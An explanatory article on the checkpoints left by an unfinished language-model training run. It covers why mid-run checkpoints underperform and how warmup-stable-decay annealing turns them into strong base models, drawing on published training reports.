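# Usable models from the intermediate checkpoints of an unfinished frontier training run

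## What is left when a training run stops partway?

A training run is the long computation that turns a neural network full of random numbers into a language model. Pretraining Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion adjustable numbers, took 33 days on 2,048 graphics processors, according to *Trinity Large*, the announcement from Arcee AI, the start-up that built it. Machines fail often during a run that long, so engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, mainly so that they can resume after a crash. If the run stops partway, these checkpoints remain. Their value depends on which part of training was interrupted and on what counts as a usable model.

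### Steps, tokens and loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Trinity Large has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 4.84 bytes of English web text per token, or a little under five characters. The model takes in some text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining checks those probabilities trillions of times against text in which the next token is already known.

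The score in this exercise is the loss, the average surprise at the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the adjustable numbers), $N$ for the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after seeing everything before it. A lower loss is better. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models (2026) published logs, data and intermediate checkpoints for six models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. That model has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a loss of about 12.4. By the end of its first phase of pretraining, the loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 41% on the correct token.

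Loss values can be compared only when they are measured on the same data. When the K2 Team switched to a new mix of texts for the second phase, the loss started at 1.10 and fell to 0.98 over 240,000 steps. This final loss was higher than the loss at the end of the first phase, but that does not mean the model got worse.

A training step takes a batch of text, computes the loss, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce it, and moves the weights a small distance:

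$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\, u_k$$

An algorithm called the optimizer computes the direction $u_k$, and the factor $\eta_k$, the learning rate, sets how far each step moves the weights. In the K2 flagship, each step covered 33.6 million tokens, and pretraining took 450,000 steps, or about 15.1 trillion tokens. The learning rate rose to $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ over the first 4,500 steps and, apart from a brief second rise when the data changed, stayed there until pretraining ended. This matters for a run that stops early, because a model saved while the learning rate is still high performs worse than it could after a short period of further training at a falling rate.

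### What a checkpoint holds

The weights are the essential part. Anyone who has them and the code that describes the network's layout can run the model or train it further. The published weights of the K2 flagship take up 758 GB, at two bytes per weight, and fit on a single large hard drive.

Continuing the run as if it had never stopped also requires the optimizer's state, a more precise copy of the weights, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and the data. The K2 Team used the AdamW optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The team's more precise copy of the weights took four bytes per weight. Assuming the averages have the same precision, which is a common choice, the full set comes to about 4.5 TB.

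The data position is sometimes more than a single number. For the last phase of Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues fed the model from a buffer that held thousands of partly read documents per processor and drew from them at random. An exact restart would have to restore the documents, the place reached in each, and the state of the random draw.

Losing the optimizer state seems to do little harm. Between its two pretraining phases, the K2 Team deliberately discarded it and restarted from the weights alone, raising the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps. With the team's settings, AdamW's averages mostly reflect the last ten to twenty steps, so discarding them loses little history. The run then continued for another 8 trillion tokens, so the weights alone were clearly enough to resume from. The loss curve does not show the restart's exact effect, because the data changed at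 the same time.

The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a stop at any point would have lost less than 0.06% of the pretraining. To save space, the team let older checkpoints expire, except for one roughly every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

An earlier checkpoint is sometimes more useful than the newest one. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is worse than blind guessing. Restarts from step 199,500 kept hitting the same spike, probably because they replayed the same data in the same order. The run got past that point only when the engineers restarted it from step 196,000. They went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times during the flagship's pretraining. A checkpoint can also be worse than its neighbors when the loss looks normal. Partway through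 a later stage of the 3.7-billion-weight model, scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped by about 28 points and had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, while the loss showed nothing unusual. Someone left with a stopped run would therefore want several checkpoints to test and choose from.

### Which run?

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on AI for power networks, gives the textbook account of training in three stages: pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses, and alignment to preferences, usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program or a second model scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

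Technical reports from 2026 put two more stages in the middle of training. One is mid-training, which *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". The model still predicts the next token, but on better and more specialised text. The other is context extension, which trains the model further on long documents so that it can handle more text at once.

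The table shows how three developers arranged these stages. The column for LLM-jp-4, a pair of models from a Japanese research consortium, is based on *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | K2-Horizon flagship | LLM-jp-4 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1T tokens | 10.5T tokens | 17T tokens |
| Mid-training | about 1.9T tokens | 0.84T tokens | part of the later pretraining phases |
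| Context extension | inside mid-training, up to 512k tokens | 0.42T tokens, up to 64k | up to 256k tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330B tokens, after reinforcement learning | yes, then training on preferred answers | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | five specialist models, merged into one | none | a short stage |

All three are open models. The leading companies disclose far less about their training, so the table is only a rough guide to frontier runs.

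Even among open models, the boundaries between training stages are not sharp. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training run on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Before any separate context extension, this run brought a model to within about five points of its long-context counterpart on documents of up to 128,000 tokens, though the model still trailed by 14 points at 256,000 tokens. The beginning of a run can also be unclear. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers transplanted part of its predecessor's weights into it instead of starting from random numbers.

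"The run" can mean any one of these stages or the whole sequence. The K2 Team's logs for the flagship alone cover eight separate runs. Anyone who decides or orders that "the run" must stop has to specify which computation they mean.

Pretraining accounts for close to nine tenths of the training tokens for the two models with nearly complete figures in the table, so a run stopped at the halfway mark would still be well within pretraining. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The term usually also covers a model that has been through mid-training and context extension, where developers use them. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or agent, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that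 year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. A model from a run stopped during pretraining would lack those improvements until someone post-trained it.

### Three senses of "usable"

A saved model can be usable as a good base model, meaning that it continues text well, does well on tests when the prompt contains a few worked examples, and is a good starting point for further training. It does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

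In a more demanding sense, a usable model follows instructions. It tries to fulfil the request, keeps to the format the user wanted and stops when it has finished.

The most demanding sense of "usable" is fit to deploy. Besides the weights, this requires serving the model at an acceptable cost, testing it for dangerous behaviour and building safeguards around it. The standard also differs between internal use and public release. Engineers inside the company can tolerate faults that would ruin a public product, though an internal agent with access to the company's code and machines raises its own concerns.

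Arcee AI released a model from each part of this range, all from the same run. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the checkpoint after 10 of the 17 trillion tokens, before the learning rate was lowered and with no instruction data. Arcee AI offers it for research, probing and further fine-tuning. Trinity-Large-Base is the completed base model, with the learning rate lowered and the context extended, but still without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Trinity-Large-Preview is the chat-ready version. The company put it online for the public straight away, though Sirovatka and colleagues call it a preliminary release because most of the computing time had gone into pretraining. Its weights support 512,000 tokens of context, but the hosted service initially offered 128,000 while Arcee AI tuned its servers.

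Arcee AI is blunter about *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a smaller model saved at a comparable point, before the learning rate came down. The company describes it as "not suitable for chatting or general use" without further fine-tuning.

The technical report gives scores for the completed base model and for Preview, but not for TrueBase. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the base model scored 43.9% and Preview 63.3%. Some of that gap may come from the testing, because the two models were tested with different evaluation suites. TrueBase is therefore an example of what a mid-run checkpoint is, but not evidence of how capable one is.

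Base models have also become harder to distinguish from models that follow instructions, since developers now mix instructions into earlier stages of training. The K2 Team put conversations and records of agents at work into mid-training. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit constraints in the prompt, the flagship satisfied 89.6% of individual instructions after the first mid-training stage and 93.6% after the fourth. Four rival models that had been through full post-training scored between 92.7% and 95.4%. By this measure, a run stopped at the end of mid-training would leave a model that follows instructions. But IFEval is a narrow test, and a high score is no evidence that the model will turn down a harmful request or stay on track through a long task.

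### Pausing, terminating, deleting

Pausing a training run means stopping it but keeping what is needed to resume it, while terminating a run means ending it with no intention of resuming. Deleting the checkpoints is a separate decision from pausing or terminating the run.

Engineers may use "terminate" for what is called a pause here. The K2 Team's control software, for example, has a "terminate" command that shuts a run down cleanly and a "recover" command that relaunches it from the latest valid checkpoint. A paused run and a terminated run whose owner kept the files can be identical on disk. The difference is whether the owner intends to resume the run, and that intention can change.

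Deletion can be partial. Erasing the optimizer state but keeping the weights makes an exact resumption impossible, though the K2 Team's restart from weights alone shows that this hinders further training very little. Removing the model requires erasing every copy of the weights. For the K2 flagship, that would include the copies on the training cluster, in the cloud backup, and in the 68 checkpoints that this open project published, which anyone may have downloaded.

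Suppose the K2 Team had stopped training its flagship model for good at step 225,000, exactly halfway through pretraining, and kept the files. It would have had weights trained on about 7.5 trillion tokens, the matching optimizer state and a series of earlier milestone checkpoints. The learning rate would still have been at its peak, and mid-training, context extension and post-training would not have begun. Which of the three senses of "usable" would these files meet immediately, which after a little more work, and which not at all?

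## Why does a mid-run checkpoint perform worse than it could?

If the K2 Team had stopped at step 225,000, the newest weights would have been noisier than necessary. The direction of each training step depends slightly on which batch of text it uses, so the weights jitter during training, and a higher learning rate makes the jitter larger. A checkpoint saves the weights at one moment, and some nearby values would almost always perform better.

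A lower learning rate would reduce the jitter but also slow learning. In some directions the loss rises steeply as the weights move, so a large step overshoots. In others the loss slopes so gently that only large steps, repeated over many thousands of batches, make progress. Developers therefore often keep the learning rate high for most of the run and anneal it, or bring it close to zero, at the end. A raw checkpoint, one saved before annealing, already has the progress along the gentle directions but still has the jitter in the steep ones.

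### A model with one weight

Take a model with a single weight $x$, whose best value is zero, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$. The number $h$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true gradient is $hx$, but each batch adds a random error $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. One training step is then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,(h x_k + \xi_k) = (1-\eta h)\,x_k - \eta\,\xi_k$$

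The step shrinks the distance to zero by the factor $1-\eta h$ and adds a random kick. Far from zero the shrinking dominates, and close to zero the kicks do. If $V_k$ is the average squared distance from zero, then $V_{k+1} = (1-\eta h)^2 V_k + \eta^2\sigma^2$. This stops changing at $V = \eta\sigma^2/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$, and the average loss above the minimum, $\tfrac{1}{2}hV$, settles at

$$\text{excess loss} = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)}$$

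More steps at the same learning rate will not reduce this excess. With $h = \sigma^2 = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an excess of 0.1/3.8, or about 0.026, and a learning rate of 0.01 gives 0.01/3.98, or about 0.0025. The excess grows without bound as $\eta h$ approaches 2, where each step overshoots by as much as it corrects. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate for the whole model. For small learning rates, the excess is close to $\eta\sigma^2/4$ regardless of the curvature, and in a model with many weights these excesses add up across all the steep directions.

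The noise takes time to fade. Suppose the model has settled at a learning rate of 0.1 and an engineer cuts the rate to 0.01 in one go. The gap between the excess and its new level is then multiplied by $0.99^2$ at each step, so it halves about every 35 steps. The excess is 0.0057 after 100 steps and comes within 10% of its new level after about 230.

Lowering the learning rate gradually works better. The best rate at each step is $1/(20+k)$, where $k$ is the number of steps since annealing began, and the excess is then $1/\big(2(19+k)\big)$. The excess reaches 0.0025 after 180 steps and keeps falling, whereas with a constant rate of 0.01 it would stay at 0.0025.

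### Progress behind the noise

Adding a second weight, $y$, shows why anyone would accept the higher rate. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 0.01y$, which falls slowly and without limit as $y$ grows, and let the noise affect only $x$. Each step then lowers the loss along $y$ by $0.0001\,\eta$. The changes in loss from a start at $x = y = 0$ are as follows.

| Training | Change along $y$ | Noise in $x$ | Measured change |
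|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at 0.1 | −0.0100 | +0.0263 | +0.0163 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.01 | −0.0010 | +0.0025 | +0.0015 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.1, then 180 of annealing | −0.0102 | +0.0025 | −0.0077 |
| 1,180 steps at 0.01 | −0.0012 | +0.0025 | +0.0013 |

After 1,000 steps, the run with the low learning rate has a lower measured loss, although the other run has made ten times as much progress along $y$. The 180 annealing steps remove most of the noise that hid this progress, but add almost nothing to the progress itself.

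The example works because $x$ settles within a few hundred steps, while $y$ needs thousands to make much progress. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the same separation of timescales in a physical model that treats the learning rate as temperature and annealing as cooling.

### The river valley

A real model with billions of weights may not behave like this toy, but Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that it does. They wanted to explain the odd loss curve of the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. Under WSD, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls quickly in an annealing phase that can start at any time. The loss stays higher than under other schedules while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply once annealing starts, and often ends up lower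 than under the other schedules.

Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss to a deep valley with a river at the bottom. The river is a path through the space of possible weights that follows the flattest direction, and the loss falls along it. In every other direction the loss curves upward much more steeply, and the river turns only slowly. For training with noise, they also assume that the river is straight and that the noise pushes the weights only across it, as in the two-weight example.

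Under these assumptions, they prove that the loss after $k$ steps at a constant learning rate $\eta$ is approximately the height of the river at a point that depends on $\eta k$, plus a noise term proportional to $\eta$. During annealing, the noise term shrinks with the learning rate while the weights move a little further downstream.

To test this picture, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and blended its weights from 20 billion and 25 billion tokens into training. Along the line between the two checkpoints, the loss fell and then rose, as if they stood on opposite slopes of a valley, which is also why averaging checkpoints can remove noise. When they instead annealed from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the old weights to the new ones. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026)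 reproduced the valley shape in a model that is not a transformer, the network design behind most language models. It also found that the curvature $h$ rises during annealing, whereas the worked example keeps it fixed.

This test is weaker evidence for a river than it seems, because two noisy points in an ordinary round bowl would also have a valley between them, and the path from a noisy point to a settled one would also lead downhill. Better evidence comes from experiments by Song and colleagues that altered the updates themselves. Updates confined to the few steepest directions did not reduce the training loss, but updates confined to the remaining, flatter directions still did. *AMUSE* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, cites this result in support of the river-valley picture. Researchers have proposed similar shapes under other names, and *Through the River* (2025) lists an "ill-conditioned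 valley", a "basin" and a "ravine".

The theory also makes a prediction about momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) argues that when the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate and does not itself speed up movement along the river. Experiments on synthetic functions and language-model pretraining agreed with this.

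Wen and colleagues suggest that language produces this valley because some tokens are nearly certain given what came before, while others have many plausible alternatives. They built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and showed that a city's curvature equals $1-\sum_j P_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. If 99% of a city's residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name, the curvature is about 0.02. With ten equally common names, it is 0.9. Predictable facts therefore lie along the flat river, and uncertain choices form the steep sides of the valley.

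When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language, annealing helped more with cities whose names were harder to predict (rank correlation 0.388). On the predictable cities, the annealed model was on average slightly worse than the one trained with a constant learning rate. This suggests that a raw checkpoint may already hold most of its facts and be worse mainly at weighing plausible continuations. The evidence is weak, though, because the correlation is moderate and the language is artificial.

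### An explanation from convex optimization

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, get the same loss curves without a river. They start from a theorem about convex losses, which are bowl-shaped but may have sharp creases. The theorem limits how far the loss can still be above its minimum after $T$ steps:

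$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_T) - f(x_\star)] \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t} \;+\; \gamma\,\mathcal{T}_2$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best one, $\eta_t$ is the shape of the schedule and $\gamma$ scales it up or down. The $D^2$ term falls steadily as the learning rates add up. The quantity $\mathcal{T}_2$ depends on the size of the gradients and gives extra weight to the learning rates near the end. Schaipp and colleagues plotted the two terms separately and found that the sudden drop during annealing came from $\gamma\,\mathcal{T}_2$.

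The bound closely reproduces the shape of the loss curves of a 210-million-weight language model under both WSD and the older cosine schedule. It also implies that a run whose learning rate falls in a straight line from start to finish should use about twice the rate that is best for a run that anneals over its last 20%. This prediction held in tests on a 124-million-weight model, where the final loss fell from 2.9660 to 2.9535.

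Schaipp and colleagues also saw the drop in a two-variable problem with no randomness, so it does not require random batches. The simplest case is the loss $|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Every step then has length $\eta$, so $x$ hops back and forth across the minimum and stays about $\eta/2$ away on average until the learning rate comes down. The drop depends on the gradients not shrinking as the model nears the minimum, and either creases in the loss or noise from the batches can cause that.

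The theorem assumes plain gradient descent on a convex loss, but the language models were trained with AdamW, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the convex theory fits so well.

*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) narrows the gap between the optimizers a little by analysing a simplified stand-in for Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. In this model, more steps at a constant learning rate do not reduce the noise, although they do under plain gradient descent. WSD still reduces the noise, but the noise grows with the square of the learning rate, so the proportionality in the worked example does not hold for every optimizer.

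### Weights as an average of past updates

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, begin with the optimizer instead of the loss. Besides moving the weights, AdamW pulls each of them slightly toward zero at every step:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,u_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight decay, typically 0.1, and $u_t$ is now the update without this pull. Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta_t\lambda$ of the old weights and mixes in a little of the new update, so the weights are a running average of all past updates. This average is separate from the optimizer's own averages of recent gradients, which cover far fewer steps. At a constant learning rate, an update's share fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. That is 5,000 steps at a rate of 0.002, which Bergsma and colleagues used for a 610-million-weight model, and 50,000 steps at a tenth of that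 rate. Annealing spreads the average over more updates, so more of their random errors cancel out.

If this is right, a model trained at a constant learning rate should fit the text it read last unusually well. Bergsma and colleagues checked by running finished models over their training batches again in the original order. The model with a constant rate and one whose rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak both fitted the last stretch of data unusually well, but a model whose rate had fallen to zero did not. The constant rate also gave a worse model overall, with a loss on new text of 2.711, compared with 2.571 for a straight-line fall to zero, when each schedule used its best learning rate.

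The averaging view assumes the updates are fixed, although each one depends on the weights at the time. It also gets one comparison wrong. In a longer training run, a schedule that fell to a tenth of its peak averaged the updates more evenly than WSD did, yet WSD reached a lower loss at every learning rate tested. Bergsma and colleagues explain this result instead as descent to a valley floor.

In all three accounts, part of the loss depends on the sum of the learning rates over the whole run, and another part depends mostly on the rate near the end. A checkpoint from the constant stretch has benefited from the accumulated steps, but the high final rate still raises its loss. Lowering the rate quickly removes much of that excess. The accounts differ on what must be true of the loss for this to happen. Schaipp and colleagues get the same drop from a simple convex problem, so the drop alone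 is poor evidence for a river. A developer can't use any of the accounts to predict how much a particular model will improve, because that depends on noise levels and gradient sizes that have to be measured. The accounts also cover only loss, and do not predict scores on tests of reasoning or instruction following.

### The cosine schedule and its fixed horizon

For years most large language models used a different schedule. After a short warmup, the learning rate followed half a cosine wave from its peak down to a tenth of the peak. Bergsma and colleagues list GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 among the models trained this way. Ignoring the warmup, the rate at step $t$ of a run planned for $T$ steps is

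$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\left[\,0.1 + 0.9\cdot\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}\right]$$

Halfway through, the cosine is zero and the learning rate is $0.1 + 0.45$, or 55% of its peak. At three quarters it is still 23%. A checkpoint taken halfway through a cosine run is therefore less noisy than one taken at the peak rate, but much noisier than one taken at the end of the schedule. In the one-weight example, with a peak of 0.1, the noise adds about 0.014 to the loss at the halfway point, more than five times the 0.0025 it adds at the end.

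The loss curve shows less clearly under a cosine schedule than under WSD that a mid-run checkpoint could perform better. Under cosine, the noise decreases gradually over most of the run, so the loss doesn't drop suddenly at the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the loss under WSD begins to fall much faster as soon as annealing starts, while under a cosine schedule the improvement slows toward the end.

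The cosine formula uses the planned length $T$, or training horizon, to set the learning rate at every step. A run planned for half as many tokens would have had a different learning rate almost from the start, so stopping a run halfway doesn't produce the same model as planning for that length. Training past the horizon is also awkward, because the learning rate is already low and has to rise again. Wen and colleagues trained 600-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and then on 50 billion more. Two cosine cycles ended with a loss about 0.04 higher than two rounds of a WSD variant.

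Learning-rate schedules that didn't match the length of training once misled researchers about how to allocate computing power. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested cosine schedules from 1 to 5 times as long as the actual training. Schedules more than 25% too long clearly hurt the final model. When a run is stopped at its midpoint, its schedule is 100% too long.

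An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all its models and read off losses partway through. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that those losses were too high, which made training on less data look worse than it was. This contributed to the advice that developers with ten times the computing power should make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion.

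WSD reduces the dependence on planned run length but does not quite eliminate it. Both Bergsma and colleagues and Schaipp and colleagues find that the best constant learning rate is lower for longer runs. In the convex theory it falls with the square root of the length, so a run stopped halfway would have used about 71% of the ideal rate for its actual length. Schaipp and colleagues tested the opposite error by extending runs to two and four times their planned length without lowering the rate. Compared with adjusting the rate for the new length, this raised the loss by about 0.01, which would take some 6 to 7% more training to make up. Their bound rises by the same amount whether the rate is too low or too high by a given factor, so stopping a WSD run early probably raises the loss only slightly as well.

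## How does a short annealing phase turn a checkpoint into a strong model?

A raw checkpoint needs more training before it performs well, but usually not much. Someone who has stopped a run can load the newest good checkpoint and keep training it on text while lowering the learning rate to near zero. This final stretch has taken about 3% to 20% of total training in published language-model runs. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule plans for it from the start, so a developer can anneal a copy at any time while the original run continues at its high learning rate.

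### The schedule as a procedure

WSD comes down to five steps.

1. Warm up: raise the learning rate from zero to its peak.
2. Hold: keep it at the peak for as long as the data and the budget last.
3. Save: store a checkpoint at regular intervals, with the optimizer state.
4. Branch: copy a checkpoint and train the copy while its learning rate falls to near zero. The result is a finished base model.
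5. Continue: go back to the raw checkpoint and train on at the peak rate, as if the branch had never existed.

The developer doesn't have to choose an end point until the fourth step begins. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* points out that a cosine schedule requires this choice by the end of the warmup.

Two formulas for the falling rate are common. If the branch lasts $S$ steps and $s$ of them have passed, the linear decay and the "one minus square root" decay are

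$$\eta_{\text{linear}}(s) = \eta_{\max}\left(1-\frac{s}{S}\right), \qquad \eta_{1-\sqrt{\cdot}}(s) = \eta_{\max}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{s}{S}}\right)$$

Both schedules start at the peak learning rate and end at zero. The square-root schedule drops faster at first. A quarter of the way through, it has fallen to half the peak, while the linear schedule is still at three quarters.

Wen and colleagues use a third formula, in which the reciprocal of the learning rate rises by the same amount at every step until the rate reaches a tenth of its peak. They also took this formula from an analysis of a simple bowl-shaped loss, and it has the same form as the best annealing schedule in the one-weight example, $1/(20+k)$.

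The learning-rate warmup is usually brief. Liu and colleagues warmed up LLM-jp-4 for 2,000 steps, in a first phase that lasted 3 million steps for the smaller model. But Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that high peak learning rates can require far longer warmups. Their best run with a 350-million-parameter model spent 40,000 of its 128,000 steps warming up. A longer warmup could make a model worse early in training but better later, so a run with a warmup suited to a distant end point may produce a slightly worse model if it stops early.

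The name comes from a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues on MiniCPM, a family of small language models. Hägele and colleagues independently studied much the same schedule that year in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. The shape is older than either paper, and image-model researchers had called it a trapezoid.

WSD was appealing partly because it reduced the number of training runs that research required. To measure how loss depends on training length, a developer using a cosine schedule needs a separate run for every length, but one using WSD can take all the measurements from a single long run with several branches. As a by-product, the same design lets developers salvage a stopped run.

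### Finished models from a run that keeps going

In the LLM-jp-4 project, Liu and colleagues forked the main run whenever they needed a finished checkpoint and lowered the learning rate only on the fork. They did this three times during the first phase of pretraining the 8-billion-weight model, with branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each branch lasted 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens, and used the square-root decay. Test scores had been improving slowly on the main run, but they climbed quickly on each branch once the decay began.

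The first of these branches ended after a fifth of the 10.5 trillion tokens that the model eventually received in pretraining. The project already had an annealed base model at that point, and the main run continued.

Branching adds only the training steps in the branches themselves. Wen and colleagues consider a developer who wants finished models at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, with the last 10% of each spent on decay. Three separate cosine runs would take 87,500 steps. WSD takes 53,750, because the first two branches add 1,250 and 2,500 steps to the run that produces the third model.

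Wen and colleagues remove even this overhead with a variant called WSD-S (the S stands for "simplified"). After annealing, training continues from the annealed model, with the learning rate back at its peak. In the river-valley picture, the weights move a little downstream during annealing, and WSD discards that progress each time it returns to the raw checkpoint. WSD-S keeps it, so the three finished models take 50,000 steps in all. A developer who publishes the final model also doesn't need to publish a raw checkpoint for others to continue from.

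Raising the learning rate again after annealing brings the noise back and the loss jumps, but the damage doesn't seem to last. On models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, WSD-S, which continues training from annealed checkpoints, did slightly better than WSD for the same total computation, except at one point in the smallest experiment. LLM-jp-4 appears to have raised the rate after annealing once at a much larger scale, since its second phase of pretraining started from the annealed final checkpoint of the first.

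The owner of a paused run can therefore anneal a copy of the checkpoint, use the resulting model, and later resume training from either the raw checkpoint or the annealed model.

### How long the decay has to last

The annealing phase usually takes up 20% of the whole run. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) traces this figure to 2024 work by Hägele and colleagues, who also found that warmup-stable-decay (WSD) could match or beat a cosine schedule of the same length. This is a demanding comparison because the cosine schedule is planned around a known end point, an advantage WSD does not have.

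Later results mostly agree that the schedule matches cosine. Wen and colleagues spent 10% of the run on decay and compared WSD-S at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens with separate cosine runs planned for those lengths. The losses differed by at most 0.006. Liu and colleagues tested the schedule on a smaller stand-in model before committing to it. In a run of 100,000 steps, a decay over 20,000 steps already gave a lower loss than cosine. In a run of 500,000 steps, long decays beat cosine on loss and on average test scores in both Japanese and English.

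Studies agree less about how long the decay should be. Wen and colleagues saw almost no difference between decays of 8% and 12%. In the LLM-jp-4 experiments, longer decays kept helping across the whole range tested, and length mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at the low value where the cosine schedule stopped. The two findings may be compatible, because a small, steady benefit from longer decays could be hard to detect over a range as narrow as 8% to 12%.

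A third result is harder to reconcile with the other two. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) tested several decay lengths on a 70-million-weight model trained for 9,000 steps. The final training loss was 3.125 with a cosine schedule. With WSD, it was 3.234 for a 10% decay, 3.125 for 20% and 3.172 for 30%. Grigorev concludes that the length is critical, and that too short a decay leaves the model undertrained while too long a decay may overshoot.

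However, a further run with no decay reached 3.188. By these numbers, a short annealing phase is worse than none, which contradicts both the other results here and the theory.

Measurement noise is a more likely explanation. Each setting has only one reported result, and every result is a multiple of 1/64, allowing for decimal rounding. Values between 2 and 4 have that spacing in bfloat16, the two-byte number format Grigorev used for training, so the losses were probably rounded to bfloat16 before they were compared. The paper also gives two losses, 3.194 and 3.250, for what looks like the same model with the same optimizer, a larger gap than the one between the 20% and 30% decays. The experiment is consistent with WSD roughly matching cosine, but it is too imprecise to identify the best decay length.

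The 20% rule can fail outside language. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* used it for a language model with 160 million weights, but a small image classifier needed a decay phase of 35% to come close to the result it got with a cosine schedule.

A bigger uncertainty is whether to measure the decay as a share of the run or as a number of tokens. LLM-jp-4 used 210 billion tokens for each decay, which made up 10% of the first branch, 5% of the second and about 3% of the third. Scores rose quickly in all three, but the team did not run a longer decay from the same point for comparison. Its tests on the stand-in model suggest that a longer decay would have done even better.

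For a very long run, the two rules give very different annealing lengths. The K2-Horizon flagship, stopped at step 225,000, would need another 56,250 steps for annealing to make up 20% of the finished run. At that model's 33.6 million tokens per step, the 210 billion tokens used for LLM-jp-4 would take only 6,250 steps. The right length for a model of that size could be anywhere between the two, and the choice largely determines the cost of finishing a stopped run.

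Wen and colleagues also found that starting the decay just after a loss spike gave a clearly worse model. In one comparison on a 100-million-weight model, a 6% decay that started right after a spike ended with a loss 0.02 higher than an 8% decay that started before it. That difference is more than three times the largest gap they found between WSD-S and cosine. They advise waiting until the loss has settled or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike. When the loss spiked at 22.5 billion tokens in one of their runs, they annealed from the checkpoint at 22 billion. After an unplanned stop, going back may be the only option, which is another reason to keep several checkpoints.

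### The shape of the decay

Dremov and colleagues trained a model with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps at a constant learning rate, then annealed copies of it in different ways, each time lowering the rate to zero over 6,600 steps. The copies reached different final losses. During annealing, the loss closely followed the shape of the learning rate schedule, as it should if the noise shrinks in proportion to the rate. A model whose annealing is interrupted should therefore already have part of the benefit.

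To explain the differences, Dremov and colleagues repeated each decay with the same texts in different orders. They averaged the weights of the resulting models and split a typical model's loss into two parts. The first, which they call variance, is how much worse the individual models are than the averaged model. The second, bias, is how much worse the averaged model is than a better reference model, annealed for five times as long.

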